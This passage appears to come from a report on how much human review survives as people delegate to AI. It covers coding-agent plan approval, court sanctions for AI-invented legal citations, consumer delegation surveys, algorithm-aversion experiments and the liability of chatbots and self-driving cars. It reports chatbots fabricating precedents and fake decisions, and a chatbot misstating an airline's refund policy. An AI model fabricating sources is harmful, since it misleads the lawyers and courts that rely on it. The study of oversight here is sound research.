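These findings could mean that people have largely stopped controlling individual commands but still control plans. The first claim is well supported, except for risky actions. The evidence for the second is mainly the 39% rejection rate and the 70% share of planning decisions, and both could be interpreted less favorably.

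A user who rejects a plan changes the outcome, so plan review counts as effective in the sense used here. But the user may not have found an error. Often the agent will have proposed something reasonable that the user didn't want, and the plan was the first chance to say so. In that case people review plans to find out and state what they want, so no liability rule or insurer is needed to keep the practice going. It should last as long as agents can't guess what users want. It would do much less for third parties, because users have no particular reason to check how a plan affects other people's interests.

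It is also too early to call the plan level stable, because that would require people to stay there even when full delegation is possible and cheaper. In the sessions Anthropic studied, up to April 2026, 15% of novices' sessions and 28% to 33% of those by more knowledgeable users ended in verified success, such as passing tests. By a looser standard that counts partial success, the shares were 77% and 91% to 92%. An agent that often gets only part of the way still needs someone to steer it. Models have improved since, but most of the evidence that people stayed at the plan level comes from a period when full delegation would have given them worse results.

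The number of checks per job also depends on the size of the job. Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Users seem to have used part of the agent's improvement to take on more ambitious work. In the cost model, the best interval between checks grows as errors become rarer, but if jobs grow as fast as the interval does, each job still gets the same number of checks. People could go on approving plans for years this way, with each plan covering more work.

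The clearest evidence against a lasting shift to approving plans comes from work where a machine can score the result. Vorwerck reports that agents at Nuro run overnight to improve the measurements the company uses to judge its driving software. They propose a change, test it, check the score and try again, and nobody approves the plan. Zhou started one at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests for him to read. This was full delegation with a check at the end, since Zhou set the goal and saw only the finished work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, that final check was the one that weakened. People have kept approving plans most consistently in work where no one can specify a good result in advance.

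## Court filings, where a machine's errors become public

When a firm merges code that nobody has read, a defect may surface months later, and it can be hard to tell who let it through. A lawyer who has a chatbot research and write a brief, then signs it, has delegated just as much. But if the chatbot invents a precedent, the other side may notice within weeks, and the court then names the lawyer in a public order. If visible errors can keep people checking an AI system's work, they should do so in court filings.

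### Why a fake case is easy to spot

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight to New York. When Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, Mata's lawyers, who had only a limited research subscription, used ChatGPT to find precedents and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. After Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith, partly because of their misleading statements after the challenge. He fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

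A US case citation gives the volume and page where the case is printed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) includes the example "995 F.2d 348", which means page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series. Anyone with access to that volume can see that the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, not the one the citation names. The opponent gains by checking citations, and the judge's staff often have to check them anyway. Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules also makes whoever signs a filing responsible for its legal claims, whether a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote them.

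Someone still has to check court filings for errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined one side about $10,000 in 2025 for invented citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees. According to *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), a guide by the legal software company Clio, the court thought the opponents should have caught the fake citations.

### The count and the penalties

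In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled that in 2023 he had expected the publicity to warn lawyers off this mistake, an assumption he now called naive. He named the post after a database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database held 129 cases in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. On 19 October 2026 it held 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from that year, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

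Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database on 12 October and found 1,492 US entries. Most of them, 885, came from people representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. There were 4 lawyer entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 (about 17 a month) and 361 so far in 2026 (about 39 a month).

The table lists some of the better-known penalties, mostly from Vaquill's reading of the orders. The details of *Flycatcher* come from National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

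| Case | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000, jointly on two lawyers and their firm |
| *People v. Crabill* | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest sum in the US lawyer entries |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | February and October 2026 | Client lost the case by default; lawyer owed $38,878 in fees and costs |
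| *Fletcher v. Experian* | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practice before that court |

The largest sums are far larger than in 2023, but the typical sum isn't. Among the 158 lawyer entries that record a sum above a dollar, the median is $3,000, which is less than the fine in *Mata* even though it includes awards of the other side's fees. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and some entries are just warnings. The judges in both *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had been candid. So a lawyer who makes the mistake once and admits it probably faces a modest bill.

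### Whether lawyers became more careful

A rising count of fake citations doesn't show whether lawyers who use AI are filing them more often, because more people use AI each year and judges now know what to look for. Clio, which sells AI research tools to lawyers, puts the overall rate at about one in 41,000, based on about 955 documented US cases out of roughly 40 million filed since January 2023. It concedes that the count leaves out fakes nobody caught and that the total includes filings written without AI. Many of the 40 million cases presumably never had a brief citing precedent. The rate is therefore a very poor measure of how often lawyers who use AI file fakes.

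There is good evidence that AI use in court filings has grown, at least among people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which analyses about 2.8 million federal filings, reports that the share of civil plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after AI tools became widespread. In the two kinds of case it examined most closely, it flagged 13.9% of the later complaints not written on a standard form as consistent with AI drafting. Published decisions also leave out many AI errors. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the commercial database Westlaw.

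The rate of fake citations did not fall steadily either. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fake, compared with 1.23% from GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones.

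Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves helps a little in judging whether publicity deters errors. Lawyers have a licence and a reputation to lose, so if publicity deters anyone, it should deter them first. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the self-represented share of these cases has risen every year. But more people now represent themselves, which could also explain the rise, and the share has since levelled off. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at about 60% in June, and Vaquill's count gives 59% for October. Courts also issue orders some time after the filings they punish, so any new caution in 2026 would show up late.

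These data don't include a random sample of lawyers' briefs from each year with every citation looked up, so nobody can tell how many fakes the publicity prevented. It clearly didn't stop some lawyers whom courts had already caught. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer answered an order about false citations with a submission containing another one, then proposed a further brief with yet another. In *LiveVideo*, a New York case described in National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, even the papers opposing sanctions contained invented citations. Courts write at length about extreme cases, though, so these two are weak evidence about the average lawyer.

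A rough calculation suggests why an average lawyer might not check citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and finding and reading the relevant passage of each takes five minutes. At an illustrative $300 an hour, checking them all costs $500. At GPT-5.1's error rate, and if errors are independent, the brief has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake. If the fine is the median $3,000, checking pays for itself only when a brief with a fake has more than a 22% chance of being caught. At GPT-4o's error rate, the threshold is 76%. Embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension all lower these thresholds, perhaps by a lot. But a fine of this size may not be enough to make checking worthwhile, and the incentive weakens as the tools make fewer errors.

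### What courts and firms now require

The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512 on AI in 2024. According to Vaquill's summary, a firm's managers must set clear policies on AI, and how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

Courts have since become more specific. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts, lawyer or not, represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", according to National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026). Connecticut's judges told filers in June to verify AI output independently or risk losing the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. By late November the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit had gone further, requiring human review of every filing that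 uses AI, which Henderson (2026) calls unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. But the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule and declined to adopt one, and the Illinois Supreme Court advised its judges against making lawyers disclose their use of AI.

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations* makes a good case that such rules add little. Rule 11 already required lawyers to vouch for the law they cite, so a lawyer who ignores it will probably ignore a disclosure rule too, and the court finds out only after the filing is in. EIN Presswire's *E-Filing Portal adds AI certification reminder for court filings* (2026) reports that Florida's filing website now shows a pop-up reminding people of the state's rule. The site received more than 1.8 million submissions in January. Anthropic's experiment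 with permission prompts in coding suggests how people treat a notice they see every day.

These rules also apply only to the finished document. A lawyer can comply by checking citations at the end, even if an AI system chose the arguments and wrote every word. None of these courts requires lawyers to work at the middle level, where they would pick and read the precedents before letting the software draft.

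Firms have their own reason to build in checks because a court can hold them jointly liable. Some have tightened their rules after an error. Two partners at Quinn Patton, a Maryland firm, told a judge that an AI editing tool had corrupted quotations from cases they had researched in Westlaw. The firm stopped using the tool on documents with case citations, according to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026). In *Lnu*, the court itself imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm. Policies and training don't always prevent errors, though. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing contained quotations that didn't exist. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

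### What software can look up

Courts can spot invented cases because checking whether a case exists is simple, so software can do it too. If a program looked up every citation before filing, it would remove the fakes, and the lawyer's own lookup would catch nothing. By this argument, public exposure of errors does the least to protect human review where errors are easiest to check. Exposure makes mistakes more damaging, but developers can also learn from it exactly what to automate.

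Developers have built tools to catch these errors, as the argument implies they would. A technology lawyer co-founded CiteSentinel, which flags citations that may not exist, and Charlotin has built his own checker. Liu and colleagues tested how well language models catch such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written descriptions of what cases had decided. Five models then checked a sample of these using legal database and web searches. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names.

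That is lower than one would expect for a lookup, partly because the models relied on CourtListener, a free database with gaps. Of 132 genuine citations missing from it, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% and GPT-5 25%. A firm that pays for Westlaw should have this problem much less often, but people representing themselves usually have no such subscription. In Canada, where a free public database covers nearly all judgments since 2001, one tribunal called the check "a simple search".

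Looking up a citation is also different from asking a chatbot to reread the brief. The *Flycatcher* lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in it did not exist.

The argument seems right about invented cases, but its effect may be slow because lawyers who skip the reading may well skip the software too. Florida's filing website now shows a reminder, and a court could get around the problem by running the lookup on its own site, if it could tolerate the false alarms.

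### Real cases, misdescribed

A brief can also cite a real case for something the court never held. Demir reports such errors in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, but judges may not find them as easily as that count suggests. One matter can contain several kinds of error, and the entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases and seven misdescribed ones. An invented case probably often prompts a judge to read the others closely.

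Software does worse here but still catches many errors. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 95% of quotations with a word or two changed, 83% of misdescribed holdings, and 53% of wrong page references. The 83% probably overstates its ability, because only 42 of the 300 AI-written descriptions were correct, and a checker that flagged every description would also score well. Across all error types, about three in five of GPT-5's flags were wrong. About three-quarters of the flags from Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, were right, but it found only 63% of the errors. Someone still has to open the cases to tell real errors from false alarms.

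Demir tested whether models answer "none" when no description fits a citation. He took 5,314 passages in which one court cites another, removed the description of what the cited court had held, and asked models to pick it from a list. In 1,670 of the passages, he left the right description off the list, so the correct answer was "none". Six general-purpose language models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those. When he accepted the best model's answer only if a second, very cheap model agreed, wrong citations across the held-out passages fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. He used mostly small models on low reasoning settings and didn't give them the cited decisions, so better tools would probably make fewer mistakes.

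The amount of human reading worth paying for depends on what a wrong citation costs. If it costs ten times as much as an unnecessary check by a person, Demir's best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person. If the two cost the same, one cheap model alone does nearly as well as any other arrangement. Demir knows of no estimate of the real ratio. It is presumably lower for a misdescribed case than for an invented one, because an opponent has to read the decision to notice the error, and can then expect an argument about what the decision means. Opponents read the decisions that are central to a dispute, so a lawyer has good reason to get those right, but opponents have less reason to read the minor citations.

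The pressure to correct errors in court filings has limits. After the lawyer in Brinsa's account was told that his quotations did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In *Couvrette*, a lawyer's side deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law in place, which the judge called a cover-up.

Judges expect lawyers to do more than look up the cases they cite. The judge in *Flycatcher* held that the lawyer would have broken Rule 11 simply by submitting cases without reading them, and she relied on *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 appeal ruling that lawyers must read the authorities they cite. But a judge can't see whether a lawyer has read a case. Invented citations have exposed lawyers who sign without reading, much like the planted errors that Hsu and colleagues recommend. Once software removes the invented citations,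 a brief from a lawyer who read every case may look the same as one from a lawyer who read none, unless someone on the other side reads the cases.

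## What consumers want to hand over

Unlike a lawyer who signs an unread brief and puts a client's case at risk, someone who lets an AI agent book a holiday or answer the landlord's emails mostly risks their own money and embarrassment. Any checking takes up their own time, and they have no competitors who save money by checking less. If people like to keep the final decision, their involvement at the middle level should last without help from courts, insurers or regulators, but if they hold back only because they expect mistakes, this involvement should fade as agents improve.

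### What people say they would delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. The survey used 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one scenario per area. People rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

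People most wanted to delegate travel and communication, which averaged 2.40 and 2.37. Learning came next at 2.26, then running a household (2.09) and personal finance (2.07). Workplace tasks, physical health and creative work all averaged just under 2. Mental health came last at 1.51, with almost a third of answers in favor of no automation at all. Across all areas, 15% of answers were for full delegation, 16% were for none, and about seven in ten were in between. Opinion was more divided on personal finance, with 17% for full delegation and 18.7% for none.

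Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation, after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for the area of life, demographics and the other answers. People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to take the lead, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. Those who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted less, but only by 0.08 points for each point of worry. Privacy worries were high for finance and mental health, but they didn't predict how much automation people wanted after adjustment for the other answers. People answered all the questions in one sitting, so those who like the idea of an agent may simply have rated it as more trustworthy.

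People who want an AI to do part of a task may not want to check its work between the parts, so the survey also asked those who wanted some automation how the AI should go about the task. In about 66% of the usable answers, people asked for help or suggestions, in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 26% they asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude from answers like this that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say.

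That is close to the middle level, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or a veto for the person. The share of people who want this control is probably higher, since the question was about how the AI should work and some people may have assumed they could say no. Still, the survey doesn't show that most people want it. The respondents were also imagining agents they had not used, and 62% already had a positive view of AI.

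Workers gave similar answers a year earlier. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. In 47 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership, the middle level on a five-level scale of human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts also rated how much human involvement each task needed. Workers chose more involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same on 26.9% and less on the remaining quarter.

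Shao and colleagues treat this as the level of involvement that workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". The answers reflect what workers thought AI could do in early 2025, and workers would presumably revise them as AI improved. Wheeler and colleagues worded their collaboration question in much the same way.

The other main question, which both surveys asked, comes closer to measuring what people want because it asked them to suppose that the AI could do the whole task. Even then, few of the 2026 answers were for full delegation, which is some evidence that people want to stay involved for its own sake. But trust predicted those answers so strongly that many respondents probably didn't take the supposition at face value, since an AI that can finish a task can still do it badly.

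### Algorithm aversion, and a small amount of control

Psychologists studied reluctance to rely on software well before there were AI agents. In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants played a university admissions officer and predicted from application data how well past business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from that data. Before the paid round, some participants saw the accuracy of their own forecasts, some the model's, some both and some neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their cash bonus.

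People who had seen the forecasting model's results chose it less often than people who had not, although it was more accurate than the human forecasts. The researchers found the same when participants predicted air passenger numbers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered their confidence in it, while seeing their own larger mistakes barely changed their confidence in themselves. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. It seemed weaker when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, though that compares separate experiments. If the difference holds, people should object less to software that replaces a call-centre worker than to software that replaces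 their own judgement.

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. In the first study, only 32% chose a model they couldn't change. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73% did. A later study varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

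| Largest change allowed | Share choosing the model | Average change made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.33 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.61 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.00 points |

The model was off by 17.5 points on average, so letting participants adjust a forecast by 2 points could hardly affect the result. Yet it raised acceptance about as much as letting them adjust it by 10. Participants with some control also did better, because more of them used the model. In another study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and more tolerant of errors.

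People wanted some say, but they were satisfied with one that changed almost nothing. This is encouraging if the goal is to get people to use good software, but rather discouraging if we hope trust will preserve effective review. A firm could win customers' acceptance with a confirmation button and let the agent decide everything that matters, leaving customers only nominally involved.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) later found, in *Algorithm appreciation*, that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues also pointed out that people already rely on software to recommend films, clothes and partners. Other studies that Wheeler and colleagues review found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they see as subjective,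 and that patients resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. Aversion to algorithms therefore seems to depend on the task and on whose judgement the software would replace.

### Asking only at risky moments

These studies used statistical models that gave forecasts. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that acts. In the study, 450 people watched an agent write messages for them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Participants had first supplied real personal information and marked what they didn't want the others to know. Some then approved every message (stepwise approval), while others could only watch (full delegation). In a third group, the agent needed approval only for messages that a separate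 model judged might reveal something sensitive.

People using the intermediate design trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy than those who approved every message. People who could only watch did not differ from those who approved every message on either measure. The intermediate design helped most when the agent had access to all the participant's information, including the sensitive parts. Its users also felt more in control than people who approved every message, although they had less control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them.

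Participants in the third arm also spotted leaks most often, at 68%, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who only watched. If the difference is real, people check best in the arrangement they trust most. But with about 150 people in each arm, the six-point gap could easily be chance, and the ten-point gap is borderline. The detector missed 61 disclosures, about one in six, and those messages went out unless a person caught them.

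The experiment supports a middle level in which an agent interrupts rarely and only with good reason. It doesn't show that people's preference for this level lasts, since each session took under 15 minutes and no real information leaked. The intermediate design also didn't make people significantly more willing to use the agent.

### What customers put up with

Often the consumer doesn't choose the agent. When a bank or an airline gives its customers a chatbot, the firm deploys it and saves on wages, while customers have to deal with its mistakes. Customers can keep a person involved only by complaining, taking their business elsewhere or relying on the law.

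Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that reconsidered handing customer service to AI. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach one. It also kept the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 staff, up from 700.

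Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself more fully than Klarna. In 2025 it cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, then withdrew the cuts in August and apologised. The staff union had challenged the decision and said call volumes were rising. Neither firm said customers had left. Klarna's customer numbers kept growing, but most people who pay in instalments probably contact support rarely and wouldn't leave over it.

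In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64% said they would rather companies didn't use AI in customer service, and 53% said they would consider switching to a competitor over it. The question did not mention price or waiting time.

Evidence from real choices is mixed. In 2019 the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment in which a financial company's chatbot made sales calls to more than 6,000 customers. When customers didn't know they were talking to a bot, it sold as much as skilled staff. When it disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. Many of these customers did turn the bot down, but they were receiving a sales call and had no problem that needed solving. In a 2025 experiment with about 70,000 job applicants, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel let some of them choose between an AI and a human interviewer,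 and 78% chose the AI. The applicants had more at stake than the customers on the sales calls, but an AI interview may have been easier to fit into the day, and human recruiters still made the hiring decisions.

Price could matter as much as convenience, but there is little evidence on it. Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median answer was $10 for a single use, and 28.8% of answers were zero. People who expected to save money were more likely to say they would pay something. Asking how much extra people would pay to have a person check the result would tell us more about whether review can survive competition.

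Some lawmakers have required companies to offer human help instead of leaving this to customers. Since June 2026, people in the European Union who buy financial services at a distance have had a right to human help before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards, if the seller uses tools such as chatbots. A Spanish law of December 2025 gave large companies and providers of basic services a year to start letting customers speak to a person on request. Such laws keep people employed and reachable, but they don't require anyone to check the AI's answers, and a customer who has received a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person.

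After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. It held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

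The ruling makes the deployer pay for a wrong answer, but the amount is small. Suppose it costs C$5 to have an employee read each answer before the customer sees it. If every wrong answer led to an award the size of Moffatt's, checking would save money once more than 0.6% of answers were wrong. If only one wrong answer in a hundred led to such an award, more than about 62% of answers would have to be wrong, and no firm would use a chatbot that bad. A firm that wants to avoid claims like Moffatt's would do better to improve the chatbot or stop it from discussing refunds. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

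### A preference or a lag

If reluctance to delegate is a temporary lag, it should depend on how accurate people believe AI is and shrink as they use it. Much of the evidence fits this. Trust predicted delegation far better than worries about fulfilment did, and people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, 28% of workers expressed worries or negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, and 16.3% objected that it lacks human qualities. Coders gave their agents more autonomy as they gained experience, and passengers came to accept lifts and trains without an operator.

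None of this is conclusive. People who like delegating probably start using AI sooner, which would produce the link with prior use even if nobody changed their mind. The link is also weak, at 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with a gap of 0.89 between travel and mental health. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, experience made people trust the model less. But that model was visibly wrong in most of its forecasts, and an agent that rarely errs would disappoint its users less often. Trust may therefore grow slowly until errors become rare, then quite fast, with setbacks after memorable failures.

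The best evidence of a lasting preference for staying involved comes from activities that people value for their own sake. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1% of their tasks, and workers in general were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. But someone who enjoys writing has little interest in approving an AI's drafts. This kind of preference does more to keep people doing work themselves than to keep them involved at the middle level.

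With errands, people also have reason to stay involved because the agent doesn't know what they want, which seems to be why coders reject plans too. The person who asked to approve appointments may have trusted the agent's competence and only wanted to avoid Friday afternoons. Even this reason will weaken as agents learn their users' habits, and about one in six of the answers that Wheeler and colleagues collected asked for that kind of personalisation.

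The lag explanation seems to account for most of the reluctance about errands, though probably not about mental health or creative work. Many people will probably keep a final confirmation before an agent spends money or writes to someone, because a tap takes almost no effort. Experience with permission prompts in coding suggests they will read it less and less carefully. When a firm chooses the agent, customers' trust has even less influence on whether a person stays involved, because customers can rarely tell whether anyone checked the answer.

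## Who pays when a car drives itself

Air Canada paid about C$812 for a mistake by its chatbot, too little to make anyone check the chatbot's later answers. A car crash can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, so if liability can keep a person involved, it should do so in driving. Carmakers also sell automation at distinct levels, and who is liable for a crash tends to depend on the level. The levels they kept selling are therefore some evidence of whether liability keeps people involved.

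### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when something goes wrong. At level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody needs to take over, because the car stops itself safely if it can't continue.

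SAE's definitions cover who drives, while courts and legislators decide who pays. The usual answers are in the table, though they vary by country. In Germany, for example, a victim can claim on the car owner's insurance regardless of who was at fault, and the insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who generally answers for a crash | Position in late 2026 |
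|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver | On sale in many countries and moving into city streets |
| 3 | The car, until it calls the driver back | The maker, while the system is engaged | Mercedes and BMW left it out of their updated saloons |
| 4 | The car | The operator or the maker | Driverless taxis in some cities |

At level 3, the car drives a whole stretch alone and alerts the driver when it needs help. This is T3 on the scale of Hsu and colleagues, so level 3 isn't the middle level of delegation, although it is the middle of these three driving levels. A level 2 driver watches and interrupts, as experienced users of coding agents do. Neither driver has a checkpoint for reviewing the car's work, because a car at motorway speed can't wait.

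### Carmakers leave level 3

Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for level 3 in December 2021, and sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. At first it worked only in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised the German limit to 95 km/h, but the American version was limited to 40 mph and worked only on approved highways in daylight and good weather. BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, a €6,000 option on its 7 Series that worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

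Both companies dropped the feature from the 2026 updates of these cars, citing weak demand. Mercedes also cited high production costs, and BMW cited limited benefit to customers. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March that level 3 was not yet profitable but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, had shelved its level 3 programme in 2025.

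Mercedes and BMW now focus on level 2. Mercedes's new system changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights in cities while the driver watches. American owners of existing cars with the right hardware will be able to buy it as a download, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. A certification lets BMW offer its level 2 system in 60 countries, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW sold its level 3 system only in Germany.

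Level 4 has meanwhile spread as a taxi service. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes seeing a driverless car from Waymo or Zoox every couple of minutes in San Francisco. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has remote staff who respond when a car's software requests help with something confusing, such as a partly closed road. The software stays in control of the car and determines how to use the response. This is closer to a checkpoint than anything at level 3, since a taxi at low speed can often stop and wait for a reply. But the software determines when to request help, and one person can serve many cars.

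Carmakers may return to level 3. General Motors plans to sell an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later extend it to its large SUVs, pickups and crossovers. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, found no date for the wider rollout. Accounts of Mercedes's plans conflict. According to Auto.cz, the company is developing a level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, and its head of driver assistance said in June that it had not given up on level 3. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, reports that Mercedes intends to skip to level 4, which its technology chief doesn't expect in production cars until after 2030.

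### Why the middle rung emptied

Liability could explain the retreat from level 3 to level 2, since the move shifts the risk of a crash back to the customer. Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) lists legal issues alongside high costs and low demand. The Chinese outlet 快科技 reports in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) that makers face higher testing costs and more legal risk because responsibility shifts to them at level 3.

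The carmakers' explanation was that too few people wanted the feature, and rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose a driver spends 50 hours a year in motorway jams slow enough for BMW's system, averaging 30 km/h, and keeps the car for eight years. The €6,000 option then costs €15 for each hour in which the driver can answer emails. At 200 hours a year, it would cost €3.75 an hour. At 50 hours a year, the car would drive itself for 12,000 km over the eight years, roughly what many people drive in one year. If a year's liability insurance costs €300, and the system crashes about as often as a person does, the maker should expect to pay out about €300 on ordinary crashes, a twentieth of the price of the option.

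This leaves out the rare, enormous damages award, which probably worries carmakers more, and the expense of showing that the system copes with unusual situations. Liability may also have led carmakers to set tighter operating limits. The United Nations rule that governs these systems in Europe has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since January 2023, yet BMW launched at 60 km/h more than a year later. A company that pays for its system's crashes has good reason to restrict it to slow queues, but customers will pay less for a system that works in fewer conditions.

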